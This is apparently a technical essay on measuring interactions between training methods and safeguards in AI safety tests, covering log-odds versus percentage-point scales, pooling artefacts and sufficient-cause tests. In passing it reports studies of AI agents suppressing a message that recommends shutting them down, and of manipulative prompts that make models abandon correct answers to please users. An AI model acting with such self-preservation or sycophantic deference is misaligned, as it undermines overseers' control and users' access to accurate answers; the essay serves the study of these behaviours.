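Rounding shifted nearly every subgroup at least slightly away from its additive prediction. In an average dataset, it shifted about three of the 738 subgroups far enough that the method would be expected to detect the shift. The 20% figure is favourable because Rahul and colleagues did not count flags on those subgroups as false. Counting them as false raises the figure to 40%, which is also what a literal reading of their preregistered plan gives.

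Such a flag is false only if the question is about the hidden scores, because the rounded answers do contain an interaction. In a separate check, Rahul and colleagues kept the irregular noise that rounding produces but made the average answers exactly additive. Their method raised a false flag in only 4.7% of these datasets, so it had been detecting interactions that the rounding created.

They also examined whether scoring could explain their strongest real result, an interaction between "transgender" and "queer" that appeared in all 13 open-weight models. Models tended to attribute less anxiety to people with both labels than would be expected from the effects of each label alone. Analysing the answers as ordered categories instead of numbers gave an interaction in the same direction, which makes a rounding or ceiling artefact unlikely. But rewording the prompts weakened or removed the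 drop in attributed anxiety in most models.

Combining questionnaire items can also hide an interaction. When Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction in a single item, their method, which combines all the items into one distance, detected it only 53% of the time. Testing each item separately detected it 97% of the time, but about half of the interactions flagged this way were false. Averaging could similarly hide an interaction confined to a few prompts in a large safety test.

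### Averaging over unlike prompts

Averaging can also create an interaction that no individual prompt has. Suppose the log-odds of a safe answer are 3 on the easy half of the prompts in a safety test and −3 on the hard half. Each of two training factors adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Pooled safe rate | Log-odds of pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 95.3% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
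| One factor | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| Both factors | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |

The pooled interaction is 1.86 − 0.54 − 0.54 + 0 = +0.78, even though the effects are exactly additive in log-odds on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts per cell, the interaction's standard error is about 0.15, so a researcher would almost certainly call it statistically significant.

The artefact arises because the researcher averages the rates before converting them to log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of the two halves would give 0, 2 and 4, with no interaction. Averaging the rates gives half the weight to easy prompts, which have almost no room to improve. On the hard prompts, the first factor raises the rate by 22 points and the second by 46, but the easy prompts dilute both gains. The first factor's pooled effect also appears to be 0.54 instead of 2.

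Converting to log-odds therefore doesn't reliably remove the interaction, because the log-odds of a pooled rate depend on the mix of prompts. It would work if all the prompts had the same starting point, or if the researcher converted each prompt's rate separately. The same two factors would have a pooled interaction of zero with starting points of 1 and −5, but −0.78 with starting points of −1 and −7. One solution is to use an item response model, which estimates a separate difficulty for each prompt.

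In percentage points, the pooled interaction is the average of the interactions in the two halves. Here the interaction is −3.5 points on the easy prompts and +24.1 on the hard ones, which average to +10.3. Averaging doesn't distort the percentage-point figure, but it hides the difference in sign between the two halves.

The shape of the spread matters as well as its width. If the starting points follow a bell curve in z-scores, pooling divides every effect by the same number, so additive effects stay additive on that scale. (With a standard deviation of 2, the number is √(1 + 2²), or about 2.2.) The risk of creating an interaction is greater when prompts fall into separate clumps, as they may in a test like HarmBench, which combines quite different kinds of request.

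Two-choice questions can produce clumps even when their content is identical. Suppose a model strongly favours whichever option comes first. On the same question, its log-odds of a safe answer might be 3 when the safe option is first and −3 when it is second, as in the table. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders, which is a sensible way to cancel the bias in a rate but doesn't cancel it in a log-odds interaction. Even a milder bias, with log-odds of 1 and −1, would create an interaction of +0.24 if each factor added 2 to the log-odds, similar in size to the interaction of −0.25 on their article questions. The size of any effect on their results depends on how strongly their small models favoured one position.

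Rahul and colleagues found a related problem with the 50 short scenes in which they described people. The scene affected the answers more than the person's identity did. When they left the scenes out of the additive model, false flags appeared in up to 23.5% of one model's synthetic datasets. Including the scenes brought the rate close to the 5% target.

### How often a mismatched model finds a false interaction

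A scoring artefact is the same size in every repetition of a study, so larger samples make it more significant. Rohrer and Arslan cite some evidence that interactions replicate less often than other findings, but this artefact would replicate very well. Suppose two factors are additive in log-odds and give misalignment rates of 20% with neither, 10% with either one and 4.7% with both. Their interaction is then +4.7 percentage points. It would be significant at the 5% level 12% of the time with 100 cases per cell, 67% of the time with 1,000 and nearly always with 10,000.

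Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated the problem for several kinds of outcome. They gave two unrelated variables additive effects on an underlying quantity, converted that quantity into an observed outcome, and used an ordinary linear model to test for an interaction. Each setting had 10,000 datasets, with sample sizes from 250 to 1,000. Since there was never a true interaction, a sound test would find one in about 5% of datasets.

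For yes-or-no outcomes, the linear model tests for an interaction in probability, measured in percentage points. Its false-positive rate was about 5% when the two outcomes were equally common. When each variable had an effect of 1 in log-odds and more than 75% of outcomes were positive, the rate was above 5% at every sample size and rose as the samples grew. With weaker effects (0.25 and 0.75), the excess over 5% was much smaller in the smaller samples. Logistic regression tests for an interaction in log-odds, and its false-positive rate stayed at about 5% in all these conditions.

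Domingue and colleagues explain the pattern by approximating the logistic curve with a polynomial. If the log-odds are b₀ + b₁x + b₂z, the approximation to the probability contains the term

−(b₀b₁b₂/8)xz.

This product of x and z falsely appears as an interaction in the linear model. The term is zero when b₀ is 0, which corresponds to a rate of 50%, and it changes sign if x and z affect the rate in opposite directions. Correcting the standard errors doesn't help, because the estimate itself is wrong.

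The same thing happens with counts, such as the number of unsafe actions an AI agent takes during a task. If each of two factors halves the count, it might fall from 8 to 4 with either factor alone and to 2 with both. There is then no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios, but an interaction of +2 when they are measured as differences. In the simulations, the linear model's error rate rose with the strength of the variables' effects and when the outcome had a floor, even one that affected relatively few observations. Statistical models designed for counts and for floors brought the error rate back to about 5%.

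Those corrections worked because Domingue and colleagues fitted the same kind of model they had used to generate the data. Wang, Tymchyk and Singmann, in *Type I error rates for ANOVA, GLM, and GLMM for binary outcomes*, point out that simulations favouring logistic regression often have this circularity. They compared two groups of 30 simulated participants, with data generated by a logistic model and by a model of how people accumulate evidence before a decision. With 100 answers per participant, logistic regression that ignored differences between participants produced false positives far more than 5% of the time. An ordinary analysis of variance, which is a linear method, generally did better. They tested for a difference between groups, not an interaction, so their results don't contradict Domingue and colleagues. But the results do show that a logistic model is not enough if it ignores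 how answers cluster by participant or prompt.

In their last simulation, Domingue and colleagues stretched a continuous scale so that equal steps in the underlying quantity became larger steps in the score as the score rose. The linear model produced false interactions more often as the stretching grew stronger. This time they had no corrected model for comparison, because a researcher usually doesn't know how a scale has been stretched. They suggest methods that use only the order of the scores, and they doubt that a single study can settle such a question without a very large sample and very good measurement.

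## Should interactions be judged in percentage points, ratios or log-odds?

Methods that use only the order of the scores avoid the choice of scale, but they can establish little in a two-by-two experiment, where most interactions are removable. Stronger conclusions require choosing a scale and justifying it. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives an example in which the success rate is 60% with neither of two treatments, 80% with only the first and 30% with only the second. Without an interaction, the rate with both would be 50% if effects are measured in percentage points, 40% if they are measured as ratios of success rates, and 53.3% if they are measured in log-odds.

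According to Rohrer and Arslan, psychologists tend to interpret the log-odds coefficient, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities.

### Percentage points count the failures that users meet

Suppose a developer has two products, each of which handles a million risky requests a month. A new training method would cut the misalignment rate from 20% to 10% in the first product and from 2% to 0.5% in the second. The effect is larger in the second product in log-odds (−1.40 against −0.81) and as a ratio (a 75% cut against 50%). But the method would prevent 100,000 bad answers a month in the first product and only 15,000 in the second. If the developer can retrain only one, and all bad answers do equal harm, it should choose the first. The second product's smaller benefit is real, not an artifact of measuring in percentage points, because its misalignment rate is already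 near the floor and has less room to fall.

Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, takes this view for sociology. Mize assumes researchers want effects in the "natural metric" of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. If 40% of men and 60% of women voted, the effect of gender is 0.20, and Mize considers the equivalent odds ratio of 2.25 or log-odds difference of 0.81 less useful.

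Researchers who want probabilities often test the wrong number. A logistic regression with two factors, each coded 0 or 1, has the form

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂.

The last part is the product term, and its coefficient b₃ is the interaction in log-odds. The interaction in probability is

Λ(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − Λ(b₀ + b₁) − Λ(b₀ + b₂) + Λ(b₀),

where Λ is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into a probability. This expression depends on all four coefficients, so b₃ alone doesn't determine its size, its sign or its statistical significance. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, made this point to economists. They found 72 economics articles with interaction terms in such models, and none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize later checked 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* and found that 50 had relied on the coefficient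 alone.

The approximation by Domingue and colleagues covered only the case in which b₃ is zero. If there is also a product term, and the factors can vary continuously, like amounts of training data, calculus gives the sign. For small changes around x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the rate is p, the interaction in probability is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [b₃ + b₁b₂(1 − 2p)].

If both methods lower misalignment, b₁b₂ is positive, so the second term in the brackets is positive at rates below 50%. This makes the methods look redundant when effects are measured in percentage points. At a rate of 10%, with b₁ = b₂ = −1, b₃ would have to be below −0.8 for the methods to seem to reinforce each other.

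Mize recommends calculating the effect of one factor on the predicted probability at each level of the other, then testing the difference between those effects. In a two-by-two experiment with no other variables, this is the difference of differences.

Percentage points also have the practical advantage of being defined when a rate is 0% or 100%. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. They measured how much more often an agent took the proposed action when it was safe than when it was unsafe. GLM-4.7-Flash took it in 100% of the safe cases and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, a difference of 1.7 points. The same comparison in log-odds would need an arbitrary correction for the 100% rate.

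In a two-by-two follow-up, Chen and colleagues varied whether the prompt presented the decision as a safety checkpoint and whether the agent could choose an alternative action. The checkpoint wording increased the difference by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models. The interaction varied in size and direction across models. Some of that variation may come from the scale, because the models took the actions at quite different rates to begin with.

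### Two objections to percentage points

*American Sociological Review*'s editors wrote in 2018 that "the case is closed" against using the product term's coefficient to judge interactions. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* disagrees, using data on 563,089 traffic stops in San Francisco. Police searched the vehicles of Black drivers more often than those of other drivers, by 10.4 percentage points among men and 4.4 among women, so the interaction between race and sex is 6.0 points. A logistic model without the product term has no interaction in log-odds, but it still produces an interaction of 4.8 percentage points, more than 40 standard errors from zero.

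Most of the 6.0 points would therefore appear even if the effects of race and sex were purely additive in log-odds. A test that would come out positive for nearly any two effective methods, given enough data, is a poor way to find out whether the methods affect each other.

The other objection is specific to safety testing. A percentage on a test reflects how often users meet failures only if the test prompts resemble what users ask, and many safety tests deliberately use prompts that don't. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied AI agents that act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions of their tests, so they modified the tests to bring it out. A fall from 20% to 10% on a test built this way doesn't mean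 that the failure rate users see will fall by 10 points. The argument for percentage points is much stronger when the test prompts are a sample of real requests than when they are designed to bring out failures.

### Log-odds as a measure of disposition

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, argues that the right measure depends on whether the question is applied or conceptual. In his example, a school texts parents when a student misses homework, and a researcher wonders whether the texts help students with high grades less.

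Simonsohn would use the change in probability for an applied question, such as how much the messages raise a student's chance of getting an A. Students who were going to get an A anyway can't improve on it, so the ceiling is real and belongs in the answer. He would use the coefficient b₃ for a more conceptual question, such as whether the messages make students more involved in the class. The grade is then only a proxy for involvement, and the researcher would want to know if a strong student became much more involved but still got the same A.

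Simonsohn splits an interaction into a mechanical part, which comes from the shape of the curve, and a conceptual part, which comes from the variables influencing each other. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ + 0.25x₁x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 17 points to the probability when x₂ is 1 but only 9 when x₂ is 2, even though the coefficient on the product is positive. Ai and Norton recommend averaging such effects over a whole sample, but Simonsohn reports an objection by the economist Greene. If the interaction is +11 points in one range and −8 in another, the average of +1.5 is misleading for both ranges.

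In alignment training, the conceptual question is about the model's disposition. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar case for AI misbehaviour. They treat a model as having many latent properties, such as a propensity for self-preservation, and want to infer those from its behaviour. Changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and they think a good scale should treat these changes as about equal.

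They used this scale to compare the effects of 12 features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the AI, across 23 models and more than 600,000 samples. Their main regression adds these effects in log-odds without product terms, so it assumes the features don't interact on that scale.

### The curve is an assumption too

Simonsohn's division into mechanical and conceptual parts works only if the logistic curve links disposition to behaviour. With a different curve, some of what he calls mechanical would become conceptual, and vice versa. Rohrer and Arslan complain that psychologists who interpret these coefficients hardly ever state this assumption, and seem to use the scale by default.

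The common curves look alike, and in Grossmann's example, replacing the logistic curve with the normal one changes the rate expected without an interaction only from 53.3% to 52.5%. But safety scores are often near zero, where the tails of the curves differ more. Suppose a misalignment rate is 5% with neither method and 1% with either one alone. If the methods don't interact, the rate with both depends on the curve.

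| Curve linking disposition to behaviour | Expected rate with both methods |
|---|---|
| Normal (thin tails) | 0.13% |
| Logistic | 0.19% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0.56% |

A model with an actual rate of 0.3% would show redundancy under the first two curves and reinforcement under the third. A disposition probably doesn't follow a Cauchy curve, but nobody has evidence about the curve's shape this far into the tail.

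### Safeguards that fail independently

Ratios of failures can be justified without assuming a latent disposition. Many developers rely on defence in depth, where several safeguards protect against the same harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example in which ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and harm requires all ten to fail. The risk is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but it is still 0.1, the same as with one technique, if they are perfectly correlated.

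If two safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose each lets 30% of harmful answers through. Together they let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The second safeguard stops 70% of whatever reaches it, exactly as it would alone, but adding it to the first removes only 21 percentage points, compared with 70 when it is used alone. The interaction is 9 − 30 − 30 + 100 = +49 points, which looks like heavy redundancy even though the safeguards fail independently.

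Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 0.3 is −1.20, and that of 0.09 is −2.41, which is twice the first value before rounding. On this scale, "no interaction" means that the effects on the logarithm of the failure rate add. If the two safeguards always missed the same answers, 30% would still get through with both, and the interaction would be +1.20.

Log-odds don't always give the same result. In each row below, either safeguard alone cuts the failure rate by 70%, and the two fail independently.

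| Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in log failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 8.1% | +44.1 | +1.76 | 0 |
| 20% | 6% | 1.8% | +9.8 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.18% | +1.0 | +0.01 | 0 |

The choice between log-odds and log failure rates hardly matters when failures are rare, because the odds of failure then almost equal the failure rate. But when failures are common, log-odds can make independent safeguards look strongly redundant.

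We can also choose between counting failures and counting successes, a question Sheps raised in 1958, if we know how the treatment works. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of penicillin for a throat infection. Suppose penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in a fixed share d of the patients who would otherwise get it. A risk of r then falls to r(1 − d), so the ratio of failures is 1 − d whatever the value of r. Penicillin can also cause a severe allergic reaction. If it does so in a fixed share b of the patients who would otherwise have none, the chance of avoiding a reaction falls from s to s(1 − b), so the ratio of successes is constant.

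The same reasoning suggests counting misaligned answers when a training method repairs bad behaviour, and aligned answers when it damages good behaviour. If careless fine-tuning spoils 20% of a model's good answers at random, an aligned rate of 90% falls to 72% and one of 50% falls to 40%, a ratio of 0.8 in both cases. Huitfeldt and colleagues assume that the share affected is unrelated to the starting risk and that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone, which they call strong assumptions.

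Independence is probably too strong an assumption for most pairs of training methods. Two training methods change the same weights, so they are less likely to fail independently than two separate filters on a model's output. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways a technique could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose each safeguard lets through 10% of harmful answers on the easy half of a test and 50% on the hard half, for an average of 30%. If they fail independently on every prompt, together they let through 1% and 25%, which averages 13% instead of the 9% expected from multiplying the two averages. A rate above the product can therefore come from hard prompts that defeat both safeguards, though the excess still matters to a developer who was counting on 9%.

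### Two opposite conclusions about motivation and ability

*Interaction in Linear Versus Logistic Models* (Ganzach, Saporta and Weber, 2000) shows how the choice of scale can affect the answer to a real research question. A long-standing theory in psychology holds that performance depends on motivation multiplied by ability, so motivation should help able people more. Ganzach and colleagues tested this theory on 5,690 young Americans, using high school graduation as the measure of performance. The table splits them at the median of motivation and the median of ability.

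| | Low motivation | High motivation | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 56.9% | 83.4% | 26.5 | 1.34 |
| High ability | 81.5% | 98.1% | 16.6 | 2.46 |

Motivation has a smaller effect for able students in percentage points (by 9.9 points) but a larger effect in log-odds (by about 1.13). Each interaction is around five standard errors from zero, so a larger sample wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The reversal comes mostly from the cell with a 98.1% rate. When Ganzach and colleagues subtracted 30 points from every rate, motivation had a smaller effect for able students on both scales.

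Ratios of failure rates show an interaction in the same direction as the log-odds. High motivation cuts the share of students who don't graduate by 61% among those with low ability (43.1% to 16.6%) and by 90% among those with high ability (18.5% to 1.9%).

Model fit can't decide between the scales, because either kind of model reproduces four rates perfectly once it has a product term. Ganzach and colleagues choose by purpose. For policy they use percentage points, since a programme that raises motivation would produce more graduates among students with low ability. For theory they prefer log-odds, partly because that scale respects the limits of 0 and 1. That seems reasonable, but they also defend the choice by arguing that the theory made a positive interaction more probable beforehand. Someone who already believes the theory can reason this way, but the result can't count as a test of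 the theory if the theory was part of the reason for choosing the scale.

### Prompts that undermine factual accuracy

Studies of language models now report log-odds interactions as well. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested whether manipulative wording makes a model give up a correct answer to please the user. They varied five factors in every combination, giving 32 versions of each prompt. One factor was whether the system prompt told the model to put accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were tactics in the user's message: giving orders, belittling the model, making approval conditional on the answer, and "reality denial", or telling the model to accept the user's version of the facts.

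The researchers used about 30,000 multiple-choice questions and six models. They measured accuracy and deference, meaning how often the model gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer. The system prompt that favoured satisfaction lowered accuracy and raised deference in every model, although the rise in deference wasn't significant for Qwen3-Max. Reality denial was the strongest tactic overall.

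An and colleagues define their target effects as differences in probability but report them as log-odds coefficients. They code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1, so switching a tactic on moves its variable by 2. The tactic's effect on the log-odds is therefore twice its coefficient, and an interaction, defined as a difference between simple effects, is four times its coefficient. GPT-5's coefficient of 2.34 for reality denial means that the tactic multiplied its odds of deferring by about 109. Exponentiating the coefficient without doubling it would give only about 10.

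In the deference results for the three smaller Qwen3 models, the interactions between the system prompt and the tactics were small, and An and colleagues describe the effects as approximately additive in log-odds. In Qwen3-32B, the interaction between the system prompt and reality denial was only +0.14 log-odds after multiplying the coefficient by four. Its size in percentage points depends on the starting rate, which can't be worked out from the coefficients. The interaction would be about +19 points if the model deferred 5% of the time with neither factor, and about −14 points if it deferred 50% of the time.

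The pattern is more robust for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where An and colleagues describe the satisfaction prompt as suppressing the effect of some tactics. For reality denial, their coefficients imply that the effect reverses, changing the log-odds of deference by +1.28 under the accuracy prompt and by −0.87 under the satisfaction prompt. If both effects are real, this is a crossover, and the choice of scale doesn't affect whether there is an interaction.

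### Choosing a scale before seeing the results

A reader asked the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) about a reviewer who insisted that Ai and Norton's method was the only way to test an interaction in a logistic model. Gelman replied that with nonlinear functions "there is no single summary that tells the whole story". The choice of scale therefore depends on the research question.

| Question | Scale for "no interaction" | What has to be true |
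|---|---|---|
| How many fewer bad answers will users meet? | Percentage points | The test resembles real use |
| Do two safeguards fail independently? | Logarithm of the failure rate | Prompts are similarly difficult, or the analysis allows for difficulty |
| Do two harmful changes spoil good answers independently? | Logarithm of the success rate | The same |
| Does one method alter how far the other shifts a disposition? | Log-odds, or another latent scale | The assumed curve is roughly right |

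One organisation can need more than one scale. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulated company, mentoring prevents more resignations per 100 on-site workers but shifts the log-odds more for remote workers. During a pandemic that makes on-site staff unusually likely to quit, the company should mentor them, because that prevents the most resignations. Once the pandemic ends and on-site staff quit less often, mentoring remote staff may prevent more, provided that the effects in log-odds carry over to the new conditions. A developer who tests methods on a weak model and plans to use them on a stronger one has the same problem, because the starting rate will change.

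Researchers should name the scale before they see any of the rates, because the first three are often enough to determine which sign the interaction must have in percentage points. They could specify a formula for the fourth rate, such as p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀ for independent safeguards, and how far from its prediction a result must be to count as an interaction. If the first three rates are 10%, 4% and 3%, the formula predicts 1.2%. Researchers can still report other scales, and publishing all four rates with the number of test cases behind each lets readers convert between scales themselves.

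## When does an interaction show that two methods need each other?

A developer considering dropping a training method wants to know whether the model handles some prompts safely only because it was trained with both that method and another. This is called conjunctive dependence, and it concerns individual prompts. An interaction is calculated from four averages across prompts, one for each combination of the two methods. Choosing a scale in advance makes the interaction well defined, but doesn't by itself show whether any prompt depends on both methods.

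### A logical AND with no interaction in log-odds

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe a simple model in which the two questions have opposite answers. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the log-odds of success are

β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

The two inputs can represent training methods, and success can represent a safe answer. Each method adds β to the log-odds of a safe answer, and the 1.5 puts the point where a safe answer has a 50% chance between having one method and having both.

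With β = 10, the log-odds of a safe answer are −15 with neither method, −5 with either one and +5 with both. Each method adds 10 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. Yet the safe rates are about 0% with neither method, 0.7% with either one and 99.3% with both, which is nearly a logical AND.

| β | Neither method | Either one | Both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in points |
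|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 0 | +5.0 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0 | +24.1 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0 | +64.5 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0 | +98.0 |

Each method shifts the disposition by the same amount with or without the other, but the behaviour needs both methods because neither shift alone is enough to cross the threshold. A developer who removed either method from the β = 10 model would lose almost all its safe answers, and could not have predicted this from a log-odds interaction of zero.

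The log-odds interaction also depends on where the randomness enters. In the threshold model, the randomness affects the disposition. Van Santen and colleagues compare this model with a true AND gate whose output sometimes flips at random. If 0.7% of the gate's answers flip, the safe rate is 99.3% with both methods and 0.7% in the other three cells, and the log-odds interaction is about +10. The two models differ only in the cell with neither method, where the safe rate is 0.7% for the AND gate and about three in ten million for the threshold model. On 200 prompts in that cell, an experimenter would expect about one safe answer from the AND gate and none from the threshold model.

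Log-odds can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose 10% of prompts get safe responses whatever the training, 44% need only the first method, 44% need only the second, and 2% never get safe responses, so no prompt needs both methods. The rate of safe responses is then 10% with neither method, 54% with either one alone, and 98% with both. The log-odds interaction is +1.37, which looks like strong reinforcement, even though the interaction in percentage points is zero.

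### A test that needs no assumption about harm

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether two exposures act together to cause a disease. In Rothman's model, a disease can arise through any of several mechanisms, each with its own set of necessary conditions. Two exposures act together if some mechanism requires both. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, discuss this mechanistic interaction alongside interaction on additive and multiplicative scales. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, found a way to detect it without assuming that an exposure affects everyone in the same direction.

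Applied to safety tests, the result concerns p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, the safe rates with the first method, the second method and both. If

p₁₁ > p₁₀ + p₀₁,

then some prompts are safe with both methods and unsafe with either one alone.

To prove this, we assume for now that each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A prompt's score is 1 if the model with both methods answers safely and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 for each single-method model that answers safely. There are eight possible combinations of safe and unsafe answers from the three models.

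| Both methods | First only | Second only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | −1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | −1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | −1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | −2 |

The average score over all prompts is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁. Only prompts in the row where neither method is enough alone score above 0, and no prompt scores above 1, so the share of prompts in that row is at least this average. If the average is positive, the row must contain at least one prompt. For example, if 5% of prompts are safe with the first method alone, 10% with the second alone and 40% with both, then at least 25% are safe with both methods but not with either one alone.

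The score leaves out the model trained with neither method, so a prompt in that row may have been safe without them. In that case, each method alone would make the answer unsafe, and the two together would make it safe again. To exclude this, a researcher can also subtract p₀₀, the safe rate with neither method. If p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ − p₀₀ is positive, at least that share of prompts is safe only with both. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, prove versions of both results for any number of factors. They note that geneticists call the stricter pattern compositional epistasis.

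The stricter test shows that at least 98% of prompts are conjunctive in the threshold model with β = 10. For the invented rates of 10%, 54%, 54% and 98%, even the weaker test gives 98 − 54 − 54 = −10. It therefore correctly provides no evidence of conjunctive dependence, despite the large log-odds interaction.

A failed test is much less informative, because p₁₁ can't exceed 100%. If the two single-method safe rates sum to more than 100%, the test fails whatever p₁₁ is. In the study by Tice and colleagues, filtering alone gave a safe rate of 69.1% on the article questions and added documents alone gave 90.8%. These sum to 159.9%, so the test was bound to fail. This happens because every prompt that both single-method models answer safely scores −1 (the fourth row of the table) and cancels out a conjunctive prompt. The test is therefore useful mainly on prompts hard enough that each method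 alone usually fails.

Passing the test doesn't show how the methods work inside a model. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example with two genes, each of which normally produces a protein that blocks some trait. The trait appears only when both genes have variants that fail to produce their proteins. Each variant removes one obstacle, and no mechanism combines them. A model could similarly have two separate reasons to give a misaligned answer, such as stories about rogue AIs in its pretraining data and a habit of pleasing the user. If filtering removes one and preference training removes the other, the prompt is conjunctive, even though the two methods act on different parts of the model.

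### If neither method ever does harm

A weaker condition is enough to show that the two methods need each other if neither method ever turns a safe answer into an unsafe one. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) showed in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions* that an assumption of this kind allows more powerful tests. With four models, each answering safely or unsafely, there are 16 possible types of prompt, and the assumption leaves six of them.

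| Type of prompt | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contribution to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Conjunctive | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | +1 |
| Needs the first method | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0 |
| Needs the second method | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Redundant | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe | −1 |
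| Always safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | 0 |

The last column is the interaction formula p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ applied to a single prompt. Four of the six types contribute nothing, so averaging over all prompts gives

interaction in safe rates = share of conjunctive prompts − share of redundant prompts.

A positive interaction in percentage points then proves that conjunctive prompts exist, and a negative one proves that redundant prompts exist. An interaction of zero could mean that there are no prompts of either kind or equal numbers of both. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* makes a related point about medicine, that the difference in risk is the only measure of effect logically tied to whether two causes act together. This is another argument for using percentage points, besides the argument that they measure how many failures users meet.

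The invented experiment at the start has misalignment rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%, so its safe rates are 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%. It fails the general test, because 70 is less than 40 + 50. But the interaction in safe rates is +10 points, so if neither method ever does harm, at least 10% of prompts need both.

*Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* applies the same formula to patients' survival under two treatments. It requires that neither treatment raises the risk for any individual. VanderWeele and Richardson call this kind of assumption strong because it must hold for every individual, not just on average. If it fails, a positive interaction can appear without any conjunctive prompts. Suppose 20% of prompts are safe with no training, with preference training alone, and with both methods, but unsafe with filtering alone. Each of these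 prompts contributes +1 to the interaction, as a conjunctive prompt does. To show that conjunctive prompts exist, a researcher who can't rule out such harm needs an interaction larger than p₀₀, which is equivalent to the general test.

With three methods, even the no-harm assumption doesn't make the usual interaction term easy to interpret. The three-way term adds the safe rate with all three methods to the three single-method rates, then subtracts the three two-method rates and the rate with none. A prompt that needs all three methods contributes 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. A prompt for which any one method is enough contributes 1 − 3 + 3 − 0, which is also 1. A positive three-way interaction therefore can't distinguish complete dependence from complete redundancy. VanderWeele and Richardson derive conditions that can. Under the no-harm assumption, one sufficient condition is

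p₁₁₁ − p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ + p₀₁₀ + p₀₀₁ > 0,

where each digit shows whether the corresponding method is present.

### Bounds for filtering and added documents

Tice and colleagues did not estimate how many questions were conjunctive or redundant, but their four published rates are enough to calculate limits on both numbers. On the article questions, the safe rates before post-training were 55.3% with neither factor, 69.1% with filtering alone, 90.8% with the added documents alone and 95.8% with both.

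Assume first that neither factor ever does harm. The always-safe share is then 55.3% and the never-safe share is 4.2%. Write C for the conjunctive share, R for the redundant share, F for questions that need only filtering and D for questions that need only the documents. The remaining rates give three equations:

- F + R = 69.1 − 55.3 = 13.8, the questions that filtering alone makes safe
- D + R = 90.8 − 55.3 = 35.5, the questions that the documents alone make safe
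- F + C = 95.8 − 90.8 = 5.0, the questions that filtering makes safe once the documents are present

There are four unknown shares and only three equations, so the data don't give a unique solution. Since F can't be negative, the share of conjunctive questions, C, is at most 5.0%, and the share of redundant questions, R, is at most 13.8%. Subtracting the third equation from the first gives R − C = 8.8, and C can't be negative either, so R is at least 8.8%.

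Filtering alone repairs 13.8% of the questions. The documents alone would also have repaired at least 8.8 of those 13.8 points, or almost two-thirds, so filtering is unnecessary for most of these questions once the documents are present. This is compatible with the near-zero log-odds interaction, which measures whether filtering shifts the model's disposition equally with and without the documents, not whether the two methods repair the same questions.

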